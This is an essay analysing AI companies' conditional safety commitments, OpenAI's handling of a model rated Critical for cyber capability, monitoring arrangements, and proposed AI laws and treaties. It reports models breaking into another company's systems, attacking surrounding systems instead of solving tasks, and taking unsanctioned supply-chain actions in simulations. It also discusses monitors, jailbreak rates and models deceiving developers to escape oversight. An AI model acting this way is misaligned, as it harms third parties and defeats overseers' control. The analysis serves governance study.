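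OpenAI's test of overall risk only partly limits this. When a dangerous model is already available, a second one may add little danger, and its developer can honestly say so. The tenth developer can say the same, even though ten models with weak safeguards give an attacker more chances than one, and a regulator trying to contain the problem has to deal with ten companies. The developer also has to judge its competitor's safeguards, which it often can't see, and it has a commercial reason to think badly of them.

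METR's proposal is the hardest to abuse because the developer has to declare that its own work is dangerous. A company that told its board and the government this would invite regulation that might solve the underlying problem. Karnofsky now doubts this would happen. He expects that, in the present political climate, a company that used such a clause would alarm nobody and would teach others that commitments lapse when they become inconvenient.

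Version 3.0 in effect reversed the escape clause, which had let Anthropic relax its strict requirements if competitors were careless. Anthropic now starts with weaker requirements and strengthens them if competitors are careful. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a model that crosses the AI research threshold, or if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

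The two approaches would require similar behaviour if everyone knew what competitors were doing. When the evidence is unclear, the old policy would have kept the strict safeguards in force, whereas under the new one they never start. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold, so the evidence will probably be unclear in most cases.

### A promise or a forecast

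A commitment that its maker can rewrite partly resembles a central bank's Delphic guidance, in which the bank forecasts its own behaviour without binding itself. Any change to Anthropic's policy must be proposed by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, then approved by the board after it consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but nobody outside the company can veto a change.

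Yet publishing the policy changed what the company did, so it was more than a forecast. Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards partly because it had said it would. The policy was also hard to rewrite. Karnofsky began pressing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it.

As with the automatic US budget cuts, a company will keep a promise of this kind only while keeping it costs less than changing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that abandoning a commitment would cost a company $500 million in lost trust, staff and customers. Outsiders can then expect it to install safeguards that cost $100 million, but not to accept a pause that costs $10 billion. The same text can therefore bind the company at one threshold but poorly predict what it will do at the next. Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern, since it withdrew a promise that was more expensive to keep than the one it kept.

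Anthropic is known for conditional commitments, but in the Roadmap part of its policy it has moved towards dated goals, which are closer to open forecasts. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's reward programme. Anthropic set a target date of January 1, 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. It announced that it had reached the goal on October 6. Outsiders can check such goals against a date, although Anthropic chose this goal, designed the comparison and graded the result.

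The new policy had its first major test in November 2026, when Anthropic determined that it had met the AI research threshold. The evidence had again been ambiguous. Zinner reports that METR used the company's private figures to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic also leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic said that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

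This threshold is derived from an earlier one that, according to Karnofsky, would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down under the old policy. Anthropic's own plan for the current threshold now includes security research, logging, tests and reports, but no pause. Whether Anthropic has to delay development depends mainly on what it knows about its competitors.

Even so, at the end of the month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also called for legal limits on the speed of AI development, though he still considers a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable". The pause supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. But without an advance commitment, Anthropic can choose when to resume releases, and competitors have no policy to copy or be held to.

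Karnofsky does not believe any leading AI company will slow down significantly on its own because of an if-then commitment. If he is right, governments can reasonably expect developers to install safeguards they can afford, but should not postpone their own rules in the hope that a company will pause.

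## OpenAI's response when a model reached its highest cyber threshold

Karnofsky's prediction was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI found that a model called Astra might have crossed the highest cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI's framework still contained such a pledge, and the company did slow down, but a security incident in July had also given it a reason to.

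### What the Critical threshold required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes existing kinds of attack much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

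A model has Critical cyber capability if it can do either of two things. The first is to build working zero-day exploits, including the most severe kinds, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. (A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.) The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

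The framework does not quantify words such as "many" and "hardened". OpenAI sets scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but it weighs all the evidence before deciding whether the model has. An internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership, makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and may do so without the group. The board can reverse it.

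If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI had to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework did not contain such a standard. Its detailed lists of safeguards and controls were for High models, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI could therefore end a halt by writing the missing standard, and could choose how strict to make it. Another part of the framework went further and required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI would also judge whether they did.

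### From August 7 to September 1

On the evening of August 6, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

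Work that met the stricter controls could continue, so this was not a complete halt. But OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, and for a model only forecast to reach that level, the framework requires "extreme caution" and extra safeguards during development.

On August 18, OpenAI described a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones and studied how the models behaved. Many Astra jobs would stay paused until staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research jobs.

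The company had also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% more computing power on top of what the monitored models needed to run. With a fixed supply of chips, the company could therefore run those models about a sixth less. Unlike a pause, this reduction continues for as long as the monitoring does.

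On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run. On September 1, it rated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

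In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It would at first give only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber functions, then extend access to more people who defend computer systems. It also warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI would not give Axios a release date, but Astra was public before the end of the month.

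The strict duty to halt may never have applied, because Astra was only possibly Critical until September 1, when OpenAI announced both the rating and its view that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI deserves some credit for doing much of the work before the formal duty began. But a developer can also delay the duty by withholding the formal rating until it is ready to call its safeguards adequate. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and it made its doubts public within a day. A rule could prevent such delays by requiring the halt as soon as the developer cannot rule out the capability.

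### The threshold and the incident

In July, other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during an internal security test. Astra was not involved, but the incident makes it harder to tell how much of the slowdown resulted from the threshold.

OpenAI's explanations differ in emphasis. Its August 18 post cited the incident, Astra's possible rating, and rapid progress in its internal research as reasons. That day the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident specifically, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On September 1, however, OpenAI wrote that after the incident it had paused some training for two weeks to make its training systems more secure.

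The dates fit the September account better. The wording of the August 18 post suggests that the two-week pause was over by then. If so, it had begun by August 4, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of August 6. The table shows what seems to have prompted each measure.

| Measure | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | The incident |
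| Pause in Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | The threshold |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | The threshold |
| Hold on the largest training run until August 28 | Both, with no indication of which mattered more |
| Restricted access to advanced cyber functions | Astra's cyber capability |

The threshold seems to have changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra. But an event that nobody had planned for caused the clearest stoppage in training and did part of what the threshold was meant to do.

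The incident also exposed a gap in the framework. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the duty to halt had not applied to the models responsible for the break-in. If the threshold was meant to prevent harm during development, it failed in this case. The framework is aimed at much worse harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But a failure of a company's containment is a warning about that kind of harm too, and a test of a model's abilities may not reveal such a failure.

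For such a failure, the framework required only that OpenAI review safeguards that seemed not to be working. It did not require a halt to training, so the two-week pause was the company's choice. OpenAI made a similar choice soon afterwards. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after another incident. A developer willing to stop after an incident could state in its policy how serious an incident must be to stop training and what has to happen before training resumes, so that staff and outsiders know in advance.

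### How much the commitment achieved

On a favourable reading, a written commitment changed what a leading developer did, even though complying was costly and the evidence was not yet conclusive. OpenAI restricted work on Astra 25 days before it was sure of the rating. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. It did not invoke the framework's escape clause, which applies when competitors are careless, in any of its three announcements.

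OpenAI's cyber threshold was also easier to test than the biological weapons threshold that left Anthropic in a zone of ambiguity. Evaluators can run an attack on software to see whether it works, without months of laboratory trials. An if-then commitment may therefore work better for cyber capability than for biology, even if the two are equally dangerous.

However, OpenAI might have done much of this anyway, because it had just had a serious incident and had commercial reasons to avoid releasing a model that criminals could use. It also has an interest in crediting its own framework. The best evidence that the framework mattered is that some measures, such as the extra monitoring of Astra, began when OpenAI concluded that the model might be Critical.

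The delay was also short, with the large run restarting three weeks after the August 7 announcement. If capabilities double every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, they grow by about 14% in three weeks. A competitor that kept working would have gained a little ground but not a decisive lead. A delay of this length hardly refutes Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly. It also doesn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate, because OpenAI already had much of what it needed from its work on earlier models. The episode doesn't show whether the company would accept a delay of a year.

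The more serious objection is that OpenAI judged its own model, safeguards and compliance. It seems to have judged the model fairly. It had a commercial reason to rate Astra High, and the vague wording would have made that rating easy to defend, but it chose the stricter one.

Later outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supports the rating, particularly on the condition about attacking hardened targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). However, this result comes from one simulated network, not many real systems. It was published on December 1, too late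 to reassure anyone who doubted the rating when OpenAI released the model.

OpenAI's judgement of its safeguards has less outside support. In OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and investigators who look for suspicious accounts. But the refusal rate alone could not justify releasing the model, so the case for release depends on how well all these defences work together.

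Outside tests also complicate the claim that Astra was OpenAI's "most aligned model to date". OpenAI had tested whether models facing very hard cyber tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra, with its cyber classifiers turned off, took unauthorised actions more often than earlier OpenAI models in a different set of simulations. Both results can be right because the scenarios differed, but a company that relied only on its own scenarios would have had too favourable a picture.

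Accounts also differ on who at OpenAI was doing this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before assessing Astra. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, which is a weakness in any commitment that depends on a company's internal experts.

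OpenAI has taken some steps towards outside judgement. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors will work on site, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, asked governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release. Both steps came after the decision on Astra, and under the 2025 framework the chief executive still has the final say unless the board intervenes.

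### The revision that has not appeared

The 2025 framework said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had done so. On August 18 the company again promised to revise the framework, to cover safeguards throughout training and release. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

Several other documents could be mistaken for one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, addresses its legal obligations and states that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence,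 that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, 日本時事新聞 reports. These safeguards are more detailed than anything the 2025 framework required during development. But the document mainly describes current practice, and OpenAI has not yet said which parts it would treat as binding if another model crossed the threshold. Outsiders trying to predict OpenAI's next response have to rely largely on what it did with Astra.

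## Conditions written into AI laws and treaties

OpenAI rated its own model, approved its own safeguards and can rewrite the standard for both. A law can take some of those decisions away from the developer, but how many depends on what its conditions measure. Conditions based on computing power mostly determine which companies have duties. Laws that require a company to follow its own safety framework make the company's conditions legally binding. Conditions based on how dangerous a particular model is could let a government stop that model, but Congress has only proposed them so far.

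### Counting computation

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that a planned model will pass that figure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. If it does, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the figure because of its abilities or number of users.

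The US executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, and milder requirements. Developers whose models crossed it had to tell the government about their training runs, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

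American lawmakers have kept the 10^26 threshold. California's frontier AI law uses it, as does a 2025 bill for federal testing described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The July 2026 text of a House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), also uses the threshold, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it as well as the original training.

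Computation has two advantages as an indicator. A developer can calculate it before training starts, so the condition can take effect before a dangerous model exists. Developers also can't lower the computation figure by training a model to do badly, as they could with a test score.

But the link between computation and capability weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year (an invented rate). In late 2026, a model would need only 3.7 × 10^24 operations to match one that needed 10^26 in late 2023. The newer model would be below both the American and European thresholds, though just as dangerous.

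Training figures also leave out the computation used when people run a model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing a working cyberattack each time it tries. Someone who can run 100 independent attempts, and can check which ones work, has a 63% chance of getting at least one working attack. With 500 attempts the chance is over 99%, although the model's training computation is the same.

Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold in response depends on its purpose. It should fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, but rise as training runs get bigger if it is meant to cover only a handful of leading developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, thinks this is a mistake. He would let officials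 move the threshold in either direction, and would also cover any model that scores high enough on designated tests of dangerous ability.

King finds a similar gap in the bill's definition of a "very large" developer, the category with the strictest duties. A company qualifies if it has both earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over the past three years. A research company with $20 billion of investors' money and no product to sell would not qualify, however capable its models were. King would make either condition sufficient.

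### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

State legislators have mostly moved away from setting safety standards themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills introduced after the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, focused more on transparency and less on liability. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government had opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

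California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and what they will do when a model crosses them. The law does not specify the thresholds or the response. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, removing that state-set condition but keeping the conditions that companies set for themselves.

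Both states define the harm that frameworks must address, but the definitions exclude some serious cases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident would cause the deaths, injuries or damage. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model helped with 100 separate attacks that killed ten people each, 1,000 people would die without any incident reaching that threshold.

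The duty to report incidents can also come late, because most incidents covered by the state laws involve actual harm. One exception is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring. Reports of such deception could provide an early warning, but FPF notes that an early draft of the federal bill left this category out.

These laws make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own policy, but they do much less to stop it from changing the policy. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission, even to weaken the framework. In February 2026, nearly two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which the law did not require it to keep.

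Legal duties may discourage strong promises. A company that promises to pause at a precise test score risks a penalty if it carries on, so it may prefer to promise only to "consider appropriate measures", which is hard to violate. Companies can also keep their voluntary promises in a separate document from their legal commitments. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, apart from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) keeps practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework, apart from its legal document. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover some broken promises in a voluntary policy, but it is unclear how broadly a court would apply it.

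A legislature could slow the weakening of a company's framework without writing the framework itself. For example, the law might allow a looser rule to apply only to models whose training begins after the company announces the change. The company would then have to decide whether to loosen the rule before it knew which model would benefit. The drawback is that a mistaken rule would stay in force longer.

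The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the state laws. Developers that sign its safety chapter must decide how much systemic risk is acceptable, define tiers of risk, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each developer still writes its own criteria and makes the first judgement. But the AI Act separately requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can object to a weak framework as well as to a developer's failure to follow it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers and restrict or withdraw a model. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

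In September 2026, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, not AI companies, and for compulsory independent audits. The advocacy group ARI (2026) published their letter.

### When a government could stop a model

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed any of the main bills that would let the federal government block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up a system for testing advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

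The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Its sponsors turned a much longer discussion draft into the bill in only seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the July version, the Commerce Department licenses private verification organisations, and each very large developer must hire one to assess whether its safety practices are adequate. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The secretary can then suspend the model's development or release.

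The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, only the risk has to be present or impending. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon poses a risk now, even if nobody is planning an attack. But a developer's lawyers could argue that a risk is imminent only if a catastrophe is about to happen. On that reading, the secretary might have to wait until it was too late for a suspension to help. A definition based on a model's abilities would leave less room for this dispute.

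Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version keeps the power to block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a licence before each release of an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verifiers to examine the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

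The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary would also have an emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In the same announcement, Celeste Maloy, the draft's one Republican sponsor, said AI companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used.

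The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, require developers to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop models. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The SAFE draft's emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, capabilities would grow 32-fold in that period, so a law passed today would mostly apply to models far more capable than the ones that prompted it.

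Anthropic circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains why this would be difficult. The Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case separate from an independent evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not ask the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

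A court should arguably be involved, because the power to suspend a company's main product is open to political abuse and, as the dispute over Credit Suisse's bonds shows, an unclear emergency power can lead to long litigation. But the court could review a suspension after it took effect, which would protect the company while keeping the model out of use during the case. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with good security provisions and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part that would override state laws.

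| Proposal | Condition | Who must make the case | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary, often after a verifier's referral | Suspend development or release |
| MONITOR Act | Any planned release of an advanced model | Developer, who needs approval | No release until approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft, normal procedure | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Developer on the standards, commerce secretary on the danger | Block release |
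| SAFE AI Act draft, emergency power | Serious and immediate danger | Commerce secretary | Halt the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department, in court | Court order blocking the model |

None of these is close to passing. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That month, Senate negotiators were also discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, but their draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

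The executive branch has meanwhile acted without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline is a fixed date and does not depend on what models can do.

### Who gains when the evidence is unclear

These proposals would differ most in how they treat models that tests can't classify as safe or dangerous. Under any of them, a clearly safe model would probably reach the market, and the government could stop a clearly dangerous one.

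In a hypothetical example, a court will block a model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous, while a licensing body will approve one only if the chance of danger is below 1%. A model with a 22% chance of being dangerous would stay on the market under the court's rule and off it under the licensing body's, as would any model with a chance between 1% and 50%. In that range, neither the model's opponents nor its developer can meet the standard of proof, so the outcome depends on whether the law allows or bans models by default.

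By the cost-loss rule, holding back a model with a 22% chance of being dangerous is worthwhile only if the delay would do less than 22% of the harm the model would do if it were dangerous. So neither default is right in every case. But someone who thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than a delay should want the developer to carry the burden of proof.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence is produced. A developer that needs approval to sell its model has a strong reason to pay for a nine-month laboratory trial. It has little reason to do so if it can sell the model until the government proves danger, because the trial might turn an ambiguous result into a damaging one. These incentives matter because developers hold most of the evidence. The FRONTIER Act would partly correct this imbalance by giving verifiers access to unredacted records at any time, and the SAFE draft would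 do so by placing evaluators inside the companies. A government that has to prove danger needs at least that much access.

Requiring approval creates the opposite problem, because officials may keep asking for more evidence. People blame them for approving a product that kills people, but rarely for delaying one that would have saved lives. Large companies can also afford the evidence more easily than small ones, and a national licence does nothing about models developed abroad.

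US drug regulation has used both defaults. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. Meanwhile, thalidomide was causing severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. In 1962 Congress changed the default so that a company could not sell a new drug until the agency approved it. Economists have since argued that the approval process delays useful drugs, but under the earlier default, keeping a dangerous drug off the market had depended on one official continuing to object.

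### A conditional treaty and a conditional ban

International proposals also differ over the default. In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when AI had reached that point. Countries could still develop AI for narrow tasks such as climate modelling.

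The treaty allows development at first and reverses the burden of proof after the threshold. A developer of more general AI would then have to convince a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a figure such as 0.002% a year, or one failure in 50,000 years, which the proposal takes from nuclear reactors. To be 95% confident of this from experience alone, the regulator would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure, adding together many copies of the system. A developer could therefore pass only by showing from how its system works that the risk is low enough, and nobody yet knows how to do that for a very capable AI.

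The hardest part may be deciding whether the threshold has been crossed. Each institute belongs to a government whose companies would have to stop if it had been. The EU's finance ministers had a similar conflict of interest, because they judged countries that could later judge them. Some institutes also have little power. King points out that CAISI, the American institute, has no legal authority to regulate.

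The institutes could also disagree. Suppose the American and Chinese institutes each have a 70% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and that their errors are independent. If either can stop training everywhere, the treaty catches 91% of real dangers but has a 19% chance of a false alarm. If both must agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to 1%, but the treaty misses more than half of real dangers. Governments that worry about losing their lead will probably insist that both agree.

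Some critics think the treaty would let countries race until their AI is nearly dangerous and only then try to stop. By that point they would have the chips, the staff and most of the methods needed to go further, and a country that cheated for a few months might gain a decisive advantage. Supporters can answer that countries will more readily sign a treaty that imposes few burdens today. Karnofsky makes the same argument for company commitments.

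The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

As in Paul Christiano's proposal for a pause, the conditions end the restriction instead of starting it, so disagreement among scientists keeps the ban in place. The statement doesn't define a "broad" consensus or name anyone to certify it. This vagueness helps those who want the ban to last, whereas it would help developers if the rule permitted development until a threshold was reached. A small group of determined sceptics might be able to prolong the ban indefinitely.

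Other lawmakers would set no condition for ending a ban. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. A premature claim of safety couldn't end a permanent ban, but if researchers did find a safe method, Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could use it.

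Even a ban on superintelligence needs a threshold. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so officials would have to decide, before training runs finished, which ones might produce it. They could use training computation, despite its weaknesses, or watch how quickly models were improving, as the SAFE draft would allow. A developer could legally build superintelligence if they set the limit too high, while too low a limit would ban systems the signatories don't object to.
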